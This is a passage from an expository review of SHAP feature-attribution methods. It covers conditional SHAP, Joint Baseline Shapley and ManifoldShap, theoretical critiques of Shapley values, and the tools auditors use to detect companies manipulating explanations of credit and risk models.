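Conditional SHAP also requires different software. The standard SHAP package mainly estimates marginal values, according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025). *shapr* (2025) describes an alternative package for R and Python that offers many conditional methods. The package includes the marginal rule for reference, but the paper recommends against using it to estimate conditional values.

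All of these methods except row matching replace one uncertainty with another. Sarpong and Commey call restricting SHAP to the data manifold the principled fix, but note that it adds a second model that also needs checking. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* offers a partial check for global rankings by putting a confidence interval around each feature's importance. In simulations with 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. But these simulations assumed the correct type of dependence between features. If an analyst assumes the wrong type, the interval centres on the wrong value. The paper proves an upper bound on this error that grows with the square root of a standard measure of how far the assumed dependence is from the real one.

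### Can someone manipulate conditional SHAP too?

Frye and colleagues argued that changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't distort conditional SHAP's results. Yeh and colleagues replied that real data have no sharp boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs. Some combinations of values are rare but possible, and conditional SHAP still uses the model's outputs for them. A company could change those outputs to distort the results while affecting few people.

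To make this precise, they defined a form of robustness. Let p(x) be the density of the data at x, meaning how common inputs near x are. Take two models, f₁ and f₂, for which

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ δ for every input x.

The models must nearly agree on common inputs but may differ widely on rare ones. Where the density is 0.001, for example, their outputs can differ by up to 1,000 × δ. A value function is robust if switching between two such models changes no coalition's value by more than T × δ, where T is a fixed number.

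Yeh and colleagues proved that no such T exists for baseline or conditional SHAP. Their proof uses a model that returns the first of two features and ignores the second. They alter the model to add a large amount, C, whenever the second feature has one very rare value, and explain an input with that value. When only the second feature is known, conditional SHAP averages over inputs that all have the rare value, so the value of that coalition rises by C.

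However, the alteration also raises the model's output for the explained input by C, so an explanation of that output ought to change. A method can meet the proof's demanding standard only by understating real changes in how the model treats rare cases.

Their experiment is closer to an actual attack. They trained a neural network on the Adult data after adding a bias that linked higher incomes to the sex column. They then trained it further to reverse the effect of sex on inputs with low estimated density. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for more than 99% of test cases. Where the two disagreed, their predicted probabilities differed by only 0.07 on average.

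Yeh and colleagues averaged the attributions over 100 people of the same sex and repeated the experiment five times. The attribution for sex became negative under baseline and marginal SHAP. Under conditional SHAP it fell by more than half, whether they estimated the conditional averages by sampling or with a surrogate.

The surrogate result comes from a different kind of attack, in which Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate itself. Its validation error barely changed (0.0277 instead of 0.0278), so a user would have had difficulty noticing. An auditor who trained the surrogate independently would not be exposed to this attack. The sampling method drew missing values at random and weighted the results by estimated density. If every draw for a coalition were unrealistic, the estimate would still have depended on unrealistic inputs.

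The experiment shows that estimates of conditional SHAP can be manipulated, but it doesn't show how much the exact values would have changed. In Frye and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for the original and retrained networks. Their retraining did not target low-density inputs, which may partly explain why the results differed.

### Joint Baseline Shapley

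Yeh and colleagues proposed a value function that multiplies the model's output by the density of the input. With the notation used earlier for baseline SHAP, where r is the reference input, the Joint Baseline value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, r_R) × p(x_S, r_R).

An impossible mixture has a density near zero, so the model's output for it hardly matters. The value function is robust with T = 1 because the definition of robustness already limits any change in output times density to δ. Yeh and colleagues also proved that it is the only value function that meets a list of conditions, including robustness and linearity in both the model and the density. In the Adult experiment, its attribution for sex fell only slightly after the attack. A second version averages over many reference inputs, as marginal SHAP does.

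The method also takes fairly little compute. It needs a classifier that tells real inputs from artificial ones, and a simple formula converts the classifier's output into a density. For a set of images, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate.

The drawback is that the attributions explain the model's output multiplied by density, rather than the output itself. They add up to the difference in this product between the explained input and the reference. If a model gives every applicant a score of 50, for example, every coalition's value is 50 times a density, so features that make an applicant unusual get non-zero attributions even though the model uses none of them.

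Taufiq and colleagues give a more striking example. Two independent features follow the standard normal distribution, and the model returns exp(x₁²/2), which depends only on the first. Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies this output by the density of the inputs, which is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2). The first feature cancels, leaving exp(−x₂²/2), so the method gives the first feature zero and all the credit to the second, which has no effect on the model's output. They also tested the averaged version on 500 inputs, and it ranked the second feature first every time.

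Yeh and colleagues' own image experiment also supports this. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly the model's output fell. Output times density fell fastest with the Joint Baseline ranking, but the output alone fell faster with the ranking from ordinary baseline SHAP. They suggest that their method highlights features that affect both the output and the density. A rejected applicant wants to know what affected the score, though the method could be useful for other purposes.

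### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues' alternative, ManifoldShap, is close to marginal SHAP. It mixes the explained input with background rows in the same way, discards the mixtures that fall outside a permitted region, and averages the model's outputs for the rest:

v(S) = Σ f(x_S, b_R) × g(x_S, b_R) / Σ g(x_S, b_R)

Both sums run over the background rows b, and g is 1 for a mixture inside the region and 0 for one outside it. Suppose we know only that an applicant is 22, and combining that age with three background rows gives mixtures that score 40, 46 and 94. The third mixture is a 22-year-old with 38 years of work experience, so it is outside the region. Marginal SHAP averages all three scores to get 60, while ManifoldShap averages only the first two to get 43.

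An analyst can define the permitted region with a classifier that separates real rows from artificial ones. Another method is to estimate the density of the data and choose the smallest region that contains a certain share of the data, such as 99.9%.

Unlike conditional SHAP, ManifoldShap doesn't give more weight to values that commonly occur together. In the earlier hospital example, all four combinations of illness and treatment were realistic, so ManifoldShap would keep every mixture and give treatment the marginal attribution of −5 points instead of the conditional +7.

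### What ManifoldShap guarantees

If the permitted region includes only inputs with a density above ε, ManifoldShap meets Yeh and colleagues' definition of robustness with T = 1/ε. Within that region, two models that satisfy the definition's condition differ by at most δ/ε, and so do their averages. Including rarer inputs lowers ε, which weakens the guarantee.

Taufiq and colleagues also proposed a definition of robustness that doesn't involve density. Suppose two models differ by at most δ inside a region but by any amount outside it. A value function is robust on that region if every coalition's value differs between the models by at most T × δ, where T is a constant. ManifoldShap meets this definition with T = 1 on its permitted region. Each attribution is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most 2δ. If the models agree exactly inside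 the region, their attributions are identical.

Marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline SHAP have no such guarantee for a region that leaves out some real cases. For example, if a model's output rises by a million for one real case in a thousand, its average output rises by 1,000. The starting value of both marginal and conditional SHAP rises by the same amount, even if the model's outputs for all other cases stay the same.

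Marginal SHAP has no such guarantee, even for a region that contains all the real data, as we saw in the earlier example of two features that always match. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a similar result for functions that are constant within each cell of a grid.

### A test with a known answer

Taufiq and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with two features, which had a correlation of 0.85, and a model that returned the first feature. They then altered the model by adding five times the second feature, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. Both versions had a test error of zero. The table shows how often each method ranked the second feature first for 500 inputs.

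| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0% | Over 50% |
| Conditional SHAP | Over 30% | – |
| Joint Baseline, averaged | About 20% | – |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

For the altered model, ManifoldShap made this mistake less often than any other method. Its error rate still rose, which is surprising because its attributions should not change if the two models agree throughout the permitted region. Inaccurate estimates of the region's boundary may explain the increase.

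Taufiq and colleagues treated the original model's marginal attributions as correct, but conditional SHAP isn't meant to reproduce them. Their test is better evidence about robustness, because even marginal SHAP matched those attributions poorly once the model had changed.

In simulations with 100, 200 and 500 features, all correlated with one another at 0.9, ManifoldShap ranked the correct feature first for more than 80% of inputs, while marginal SHAP ranked the wrong one first for more than 90%.

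ManifoldShap also worked well with poor density estimates. In a simulation with 50 features, it was right for 78.5% to 81.0% of inputs, whether it used the exact density or rough estimates. It uses the density only to decide whether an input is inside the region, so a large error often makes no difference. Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies by the density, and it was right for at most 17.5% of inputs.

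### The COMPAS test

Taufiq and colleagues then tried ManifoldShap on COMPAS models that used made-up columns as decoys, like those Slack and colleagues had built to fool SHAP. Unlike Slack and colleagues, they made these columns closely match race. Each column was 1 for about 90% of African-American defendants and 0 for everyone else.

Across 500 explained cases, marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline SHAP all ranked a made-up column first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a made-up column first. The results were similar for the Communities and Crime dataset.

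These results probably overstate how well ManifoldShap would work in an audit. The experiment used the same detector to decide when the model applied its harmless rule and which mixtures ManifoldShap discarded, so ManifoldShap never ran the harmless rule. An auditor would have to build a separate detector, and wherever the two disagreed, the harmless rule could still affect the attributions. Conditional SHAP was also at a disadvantage because the made-up columns were correlated with race.

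### How large should the permitted region be?

A larger region brings ManifoldShap closer to marginal SHAP. If the region includes every possible input, the two are identical and the protection disappears. A smaller region gives more protection but discards more of the comparisons that show how the model uses each feature.

Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two features whose values lay close to a wavy line and a model that used only the first, so the second feature's attribution should have been zero. It was zero when the region covered everything. As they shrank the region to 90% and then 85% of the data, the attributions spread out around zero but stayed closer to it than those from conditional SHAP. At 80%, they were no longer centred on zero.

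Strong correlation has a similar effect because it makes the region thin. In the earlier example, the two features always match, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic. Suppose the model returns X1 and SHAP explains (1, 1). When only X2 is known, ManifoldShap discards the mixture (0, 1) and keeps (1, 1), so the value is 1 instead of 1/2. Each feature then gets 1/4, as under conditional SHAP, although the model ignores X2. Taufiq and colleagues also found that the two methods converged in a simulation with a correlation of 0.99. ManifoldShap is therefore least able to separate two features when they are most closely related, as postcode and race may be.

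If the company sets the region's boundary, it also decides who gets an explanation. ManifoldShap's definition requires the explained input to be inside the region, so a region that covers 99% of the data leaves one real person in a hundred without an explanation. The people left out may include members of small minorities or people with unusual careers, whom an auditor might particularly want to protect. A model could treat them very differently without changing anyone else's attributions.

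ManifoldShap also doesn't stop a company from choosing which background rows to use. In the earlier example, a sample of only experienced men shrank the attribution for sex. Every mixture in that example was realistic, so ManifoldShap would give the same misleading result.

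## Does an exact Shapley value rank features by importance?

An exact Shapley value ranks features by importance only if importance means a feature's average effect on the output when features are added in every possible order. The ranking can give a wrong answer to someone who wants to know which features settled a decision, or what would happen if one of them changed, even if the analyst computes every value exactly, uses unmanipulated data and runs the model only on realistic inputs.

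### A zero for the feature that settles the score

Suppose a lender's model uses only sex and income. Half of the applicants are women, half have a high income, and the two features are independent. The model gives these scores:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 |
| Man | 2 | −2 |

The average score is 1/2. To explain the score of a high-income woman, SHAP also uses the average for women, which is 1, and the average for people with high incomes, which is 3/2. Adding sex first raises the score from 1/2 to 1, while adding it after income lowers the score from 3/2 to 1. These changes cancel, so sex gets an attribution of 0. Income adds 1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so it gets +1/2.

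Yet this woman would score 1 whatever her income, while a man with the same income scores 2. SHAP ranks income first, though it makes no difference to her score, and gives zero to sex, which determines it. The usual explanations don't apply here. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree, and all four kinds of applicant exist, so there are no off-manifold inputs.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses an example with the same four coalition values to argue that SHAP's standard definition is flawed. The argument uses a definition of relevance that *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) applied to SHAP. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.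 A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

For the high-income woman, sex alone is enough to determine the score. Income alone is not, because a man with a high income gets a different score. Sex is therefore relevant and income is irrelevant. Changing an irrelevant feature is also never necessary to change the prediction, because any set of changes that alters the prediction would still do so with that feature left as it was.

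### How general is the problem?

The first paper found such cases by searching through functions with a few yes-or-no features. Later that year, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such cases exist for arbitrarily many features. Both papers assume that every combination of feature values is equally common.

In one of their examples, an irrelevant feature has the largest attribution. In everyday terms, a lender sends an application for manual review if the applicant's account is open and exactly two of three documents are in order. One applicant has an open account and all three documents in order, so there is no review. The account is irrelevant here because three valid documents rule out a review whether or not it is open. But SHAP gives each document about −0.12 and the open account +0.17. When nothing else is known, learning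 that the account is open doubles the chance of a review from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP counts this increase toward the account's attribution.

The proofs show that with nine features, at least 65,534 functions give a relevant feature an attribution of zero for some input. This is a tiny share of the 2^512 yes-or-no functions of nine features, a number with 155 digits. The lower bounds alone don't show that the problem is common, but Huang and Marques-Silva call them loose, so the true share could be much larger.

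Exact Shapley values can also misrank features when the inputs are real numbers and the output has no sudden jumps. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs such models, with a limit on the output's slope. Létoffé and colleagues repeat one that takes two numbers between 0 and 2 and always returns 1 when the first number is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature's attribution is 0. The irrelevant second feature's attribution equals a positive constant in the model's formula, so the model's designer can make it as large as they like. (The paper reports 1/2, but at its stated setting the value is 1/4.) These examples prove that such models exist, but they don't show how often a model trained on real data behaves this way.

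### What the zero means

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to measure sufficiency. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), though critical of SHAP, suggests reading the attributions as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output.

On that reading, the zero makes sense. Women score 1 on average and men score 0, so being a woman lifts this applicant above the overall average. But among people with high incomes, women score one point less than men. These two effects cancel, which *Null importance* notes can happen. The model does use income, which separates men who score 2 from men who score −2.

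The analyst can also ask a more specific question by choosing a different background. If SHAP compares the woman only with high-income men, sex gets an attribution of −1 and income gets 0. A global ranking would also be less misleading, because the average absolute attribution across the four kinds of applicant is 1/2 for sex and 1 for income.

This reply justifies treating the Shapley value as a measure of something, but not reading it the way people commonly do. A rejected applicant who asks what decided her case isn't asking for an average over coalitions of features, and neither is a court that wants to know whether she would have scored higher as a man. The sharper background helps only an analyst who already suspects that sex played a part.

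### Scores based on sufficiency

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's rule for dividing credit. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the rule and proposes a new value function, which is 1 if the coalition is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the high-income woman, sex gets 1 and income gets 0. In the review example, each document gets 1/3 and the account gets 0.

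The corrected scores have significant drawbacks. They add up to 1 instead of to the gap between the prediction and the average, and they are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt. They also treat a feature as insufficient even if it determines the outcome for all but one applicant in a million.

When the output is a number, someone must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Suppose a linear score depends heavily on income and slightly on age. With a tight tolerance, neither feature is sufficient alone, so they tie at 1/2 each. With a looser tolerance, age's value may drop to zero.

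For complex models, proving that a coalition is sufficient can take too long, so the tool nuSHAP looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs. If values in the sample seldom repeat, one feature may single out the explained row, as with row matching, and every feature will then look sufficient.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP with those from the SHAP library on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on the Adult dataset, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the datasets but not for the iris data. Low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but it can't show which one is right, since each is correct by its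 own value function.

### Is adding up the right idea?

Kumar and colleagues question additivity, the game theorists' condition that shares in separate games add up. They see little reason to impose it on a model that doesn't itself add up separate effects. Their critique doesn't depend on sufficiency.

Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so only the full set of features has a nonzero value and every feature gets an equal share. With feature values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each attribution is about 6.7. Equal credit is defensible because setting any of the three to its average would make the output zero. But it hides a difference in sensitivity that a user might care about, since raising the first feature by one doubles the output, while raising the third by one increases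 it by only a tenth.

They also show that a duplicate column can change the credit given to other features under conditional SHAP. The first game in this reference had an output of 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both, which gave A 3 and B 2. Adding C, an exact copy of B, raises A's attribution to 3.3 and gives B and C 0.8 each. If B were a protected feature and C a harmless-looking copy of it, audits with and without C would produce different figures for both A and B, even though the model was effectively the same.

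In a third example, the model returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible output, so x has an attribution of +2. This person might take the positive attribution and above-average value as advice to raise x further, which would lower the output.

### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

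*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of example to a theorem covering every linear attribution method with local accuracy. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP meets both conditions, but conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense when features are correlated.

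With only one feature, the attribution is the model's output minus its average output. If an applicant who earns $50,000 scores 50 and the average score is 40, income gets +10. Scores could be rising or falling with income around $50,000, because a designer can adjust the scores of people with very different incomes to keep the average at 40. The theorem extends this to many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near the explained input, some model has both.

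Therefore, no rule based on the attribution alone can reliably distinguish models whose output rises with income from models whose output falls. If a rule correctly classifies each falling model at least 80% of the time, it also misclassifies some rising model as falling at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The features must be continuous, with some background data outside the neighbourhood in question, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. The theorem also requires a rule to work for every model in the class, so a rule could fail and still be right about most models that people train.

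Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at typical cases too. In a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, some tabular and some of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the change in output. SHAP attributions were close to random guessing in accuracy when used to predict whether raising a feature would help or to detect whether the output was sensitive to it. On simple tables, methods that use only the model's local slope could do better.

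The first of those two results counts more against the decision rule than against SHAP. The rule took a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and this fails even for a linear model. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise the score. Checking whether the value is above or below the background average would fix the linear case, but the theorem rules out any fix that works for all flexible models.

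### When an attribution is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), previously titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examines what a reader learns from an explanation. The reader starts with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The prediction rules out some of them, and the attributions rule out more. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone. The paper measures this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

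By this definition, exact marginal SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Apart from the overall average, a person's attributions depend only on inputs that share at least one value with that person. A very deep tree can have a rule only for incomes between $49,999 and $50,001. For an applicant who earns $50,000, that rule could shift attribution from income to age while leaving the applicant's own score, and almost everyone else's, unchanged. A reader who can't rule out such trees learns very little from the attributions about how the model scores other people.

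Günther and colleagues conclude that single explanations of large random forests and deep neural networks provide no tangible information about the model. That follows if the reader knows only that the model belongs to a very large class. Ordinary training programs probably don't produce every strange tree that the proof allows, and a reader who could exclude the strange ones might learn something. But the reader can't tell from the attributions whether the model is one of them. The result for shallow trees also leaves the question open for gradient boosting, because hundreds of shallow trees can add up to a complicated function.

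Günther and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper on explanation cards that SHAP values become informative if they come with a stability guarantee. The guarantee is that the attributions stay within a small tolerance for everyone in a region around the explained input, and that this region contains a positive share of the population.

Even stable attributions can suggest the wrong direction for a feature's effect. In a model of heart disease, the attributions for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a chart of age's attributions doesn't show those changes.

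This can't happen if the model is additive, that is, a sum of separate functions of each feature. Each attribution then depends only on its own feature and shows exactly how the prediction changes with it. For other models, Günther and colleagues proved an approximate version, based on how much a feature's attributions vary among people with the same value of that feature. If the average variance within a region is at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model matches the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features whose attributions typically vary by one percentage point, it allows a typical error of ten points.

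### Different games with the same Shapley values

An explanation of ten features reduces 1,024 coalition values to ten attributions, so many different games share the same Shapley values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can matter for the ranking. The two games below differ only in the values for C alone and for A and B together.

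| Coalition | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 in both games, so the ranking is A, B, C. In the first game, that is a good order for adding the features. In the second, someone who could keep only two features should choose A and C, which give 4, over A and B, which give 3.

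Li and colleagues score a ranking by adding the features one at a time from the top down and summing the outputs after each addition. In the second game, the order A, C, B scores 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, while the Shapley order scores 12. They proved that with three or more features, the possible rankings fall into at least two groups, and that any game can be altered, without changing its Shapley values, so that its best rankings all lie in any chosen group.

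The theorem allows any numbers as coalition values, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained models. The scoring method also gives higher scores to features that raise the output. It therefore suits a ranking by signed attribution better than the usual SHAP ranking by absolute size, in which a feature that lowers the output can come first.

Like Kumar and colleagues, Li and colleagues trace the weakness to additivity. A random search quickly found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best of the 24 possible orders, but when the games are added together, the Shapley ranking is the worst. Li and colleagues propose alternatives that drop additivity and fit the coalition values more closely, and these showed promise under the same scoring method. Dropping additivity has a practical drawback, because Tree SHAP relies on it to explain a model one tree at a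 time.

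## What can an auditor check?

An auditor who sees only the reported attributions can check little beyond their arithmetic. An auditor who can also run the model, draw records from the full data and read the code that prepares those records can detect most known ways of manipulating SHAP. Each level of access in the table includes the ones above it.

| What the auditor can see | What they can catch | What they can still miss |
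|---|---|---|
| Reported attributions | Attributions that don't add up to the score | Disguised models, selected background rows, most recoding |
| The model's answers to queries | Direct use of a protected feature; disguised models, if the auditor has trustworthy records | Selected background rows, if the company supplies them; answers changed for the audit |
| The full data | Selected background rows; gaps in outcomes between groups | Recoding that happened before the auditor received the data |
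| The model and its preprocessing code | Hidden rules and recoding | A model the company picked from many because its ranking looked good |

### Reported attributions only

The attributions must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, so an auditor who knows both numbers can spot a recoding that changed the score. In the earlier linear example, putting a 30-year-old in the under-50 group raised the output by 0.20, so the attributions would add up to 0.20 too much even if the decision stayed the same. But the sum is also correct for a disguised model or a selected background, so this check can't detect either. The auditor can also count the non-zero attributions, since exactly ten in a model with many features would suggest that the company used Kernel SHAP's default cut-off.

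Outsiders who can see a system's outputs but can't submit inputs sometimes train a stand-in model to imitate the system, then explain the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues tested this approach on an audit that the news organisation The Markup had done of Amazon's product recommendations. They ran SHAP on The Markup's stand-in, a random forest, and on another random forest with default settings. The two explanations contradicted each other. A ranking made this way may reflect how the auditor built the stand-in.

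According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a company can publish every prediction and still present a misleadingly fair explanation if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### The power to query the model

Running SHAP independently is not enough, because Slack and colleagues designed their disguised models to fool an auditor who can submit inputs but can't read the code. A simpler test that needs only the same access is to change only the protected feature in real records and count how many decisions change. To evade the test, a disguised model would have to detect that these records are artificial, which is hard when only one value differs from a real person's. The test would miss a model that discriminates through other columns, as Frye and colleagues' retrained network could.

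Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a way to detect the disguise itself. Their method, KNN-CAD, checks whether the model treats SHAP's artificial inputs as it treats similar real people. It needs only the model's final decisions:

1. The auditor collects realistic records and runs the model on them.
2. For each new input, KNN-CAD finds the most similar of these reference records and sorts them by the decision the model gave them.
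3. It measures the typical distance to the neighbours with the same decision as the new input (s) and to those with the other decision (o). The input's score is o / (s + o).
4. It also scores the reference records and uses a low percentile of their scores as the threshold for suspicious inputs.

Suppose a disguised model labels a real defendant high-risk because of race. SHAP then changes the defendant's age and several other values, and the model labels the resulting mixture low-risk because it has switched to its harmless rule. If the nearest high-risk records are 1 unit away from the mixture and the nearest low-risk records are 3 units away, the mixture scores 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25. If the model had kept its high-risk label, the score would have been 0.75.

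To test whether a model was built to mislead SHAP, the auditor holds back some reference records, generates SHAP's artificial inputs around them and compares the model's scores on the two sets. The test compares the area under each set's cumulative distribution, which for scores between 0 and 1 is essentially the same as comparing averages. If the artificial inputs score much lower than the real records, the model probably applies a separate rule to them.

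The program can use the same scores to repair the explanation. It discards artificial inputs that score below the threshold and generates more until it has enough. ManifoldShap also discards inputs, but based only on whether they look realistic, while KNN-CAD also uses the model's decision.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested both steps on models like those of Slack and colleagues. The table shows their results for SHAP. The score gap is the difference between the two areas, and the match is the rank correlation between the attributions and the features the model used.

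| Dataset | Decoys | Gap, openly biased | Gap, disguised | Match, openly biased | Match, disguised | Match, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS | 2 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit | 1 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

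Every disguised model had a larger gap than every undisguised one, so any threshold between 0 and just under 0.12 would have caught all five disguised models without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between about 0.11 and 0.12 would have worked. But an auditor has to set the threshold before seeing the results, and the undisguised models in this test followed a simple rule based on one feature. A complicated model could cause false alarms because it can behave erratically on off-manifold inputs even if nobody designed it to deceive.

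The evidence for the repair is harder to interpret. The match is low even for undisguised models, probably because only one feature matters and the order of the rest is mostly noise. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the disguise hardly changed the match. A more direct comparison favours the repair, since the repaired attributions were almost the same as those SHAP gave without the disguise.

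### Why the reference records must be trustworthy

KNN-CAD relies on the model applying its real rule to the reference records. If a company supplied records that its detector classed as artificial, the model would apply the harmless rule to them as well as to SHAP's inputs. The model's outputs on the two sets would then agree, and the auditor would miss the manipulation.

Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor collects the records independently, and acknowledge that this can be difficult or expensive. Their experiments used the held-back part of each public dataset, which resembles the training data more closely than an outside auditor's records might. The method didn't need many records, and its accuracy hardly fell when it used only a tenth of the COMPAS data.

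Queries can also be costly, and a sudden flood of them could alert the company. About 1,000 artificial inputs were enough to detect manipulation consistently on COMPAS, whereas explaining the whole test set with SHAP would take millions. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that gives deceptive outputs only occasionally.

### Changing how SHAP samples

An auditor can also make SHAP's inputs harder to recognise. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows that resemble the explained input. The weight of each row is

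exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the row and the explained input on the missing features, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the earlier example of a 22-year-old, three mixtures scored 40, 46 and 94, and marginal SHAP averaged them to 60. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and almost 0 for the impossible third mixture, Neighbourhood SHAP would give 42.

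Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested Neighbourhood SHAP on a disguised COMPAS model, using ten randomly chosen people. The decoy had no effect on the attributions, and race got a larger share of the total than under Kernel SHAP. Detectors were also much worse at telling the artificial inputs from real ones.

Neighbourhood SHAP explains the gap between a person's score and the average score of similar people, so its attributions can differ from those of ordinary (marginal) SHAP even without manipulation. In a model of bicycle rentals, marginal SHAP gave a hot day's temperature a positive attribution because warm days generally have more rentals. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth, which compares the day mainly with similar days, gave it a negative attribution because, among hot days, the hotter ones tended to have slightly fewer rentals.

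A narrow neighbourhood could shrink the attribution of a protected feature such as race, even in an openly biased model, because a background row with a different race is farther from the applicant than an otherwise identical row with the same race, and so counts for less. Distances also become less meaningful when there are many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions for a range of bandwidths, which takes no extra runs of the model. The plot would make it harder for a company to report only the attributions from the most convenient bandwidth.

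Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, instead replaced SHAP's usual background with artificial rows from a program that had learned how the features relate. (Dieselgate was the scandal over cars whose software cut emissions only during official tests.) They also let the attacker use such programs to train its detector. The best program, based on random forests, made SHAP harder to fool. The change helped SHAP less than it helped LIME, probably because SHAP still mixes the generated rows with the input being explained.

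For LIME, the change helped on COMPAS and German Credit but not on Communities and Crime, where many columns are shares that must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the generators failed to reproduce these strict relationships, while the attacker's detector learned them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that the law should give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

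### The full data

An auditor with the full data can draw the background rows uniformly at random, which prevents the kind of selection that Fool SHAP relies on. The only remaining sampling error is random, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Repeated draws show how much the ranking varies by chance.

The auditor might not need every complete record to do this. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the auditor could use the list of everyone's sex and score to pick 200 people at random from each group and request their records. This would reveal no more personal data than letting the company choose the people. The auditor could then expose many substitutions by running the model on each record and comparing the result with the listed score. The auditor would still need to confirm that the list was complete, for example by checking it against the number of applications the company received.

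Random selection doesn't help if someone has already recoded the columns, as the vendor does in Hwang and colleagues' scenario. The auditor should therefore ask for the original application fields and compare them with the prepared columns. An age column with only two values, or a race column that puts White and Black people in one category, would then be easy to spot.

### The model and its preprocessing code

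An auditor who has the code can treat data preparation as part of the model and explain the whole path from the original form to the decision. If the company grouped ages only for its own explanation, its attributions will generally differ from the auditor's. The code may also contain a separate rule for artificial inputs.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that even full access has limits. It describes two ways to steer a model without making it noticeably less accurate. One is to edit a trained model's parameters. An auditor can't detect this by querying the model, but can by rerunning the training code on the training data, which produces the original model instead of the edited one. The other is to train many reasonable models and keep the most convenient one. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal this, because it reproduces exactly the model the company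 disclosed.

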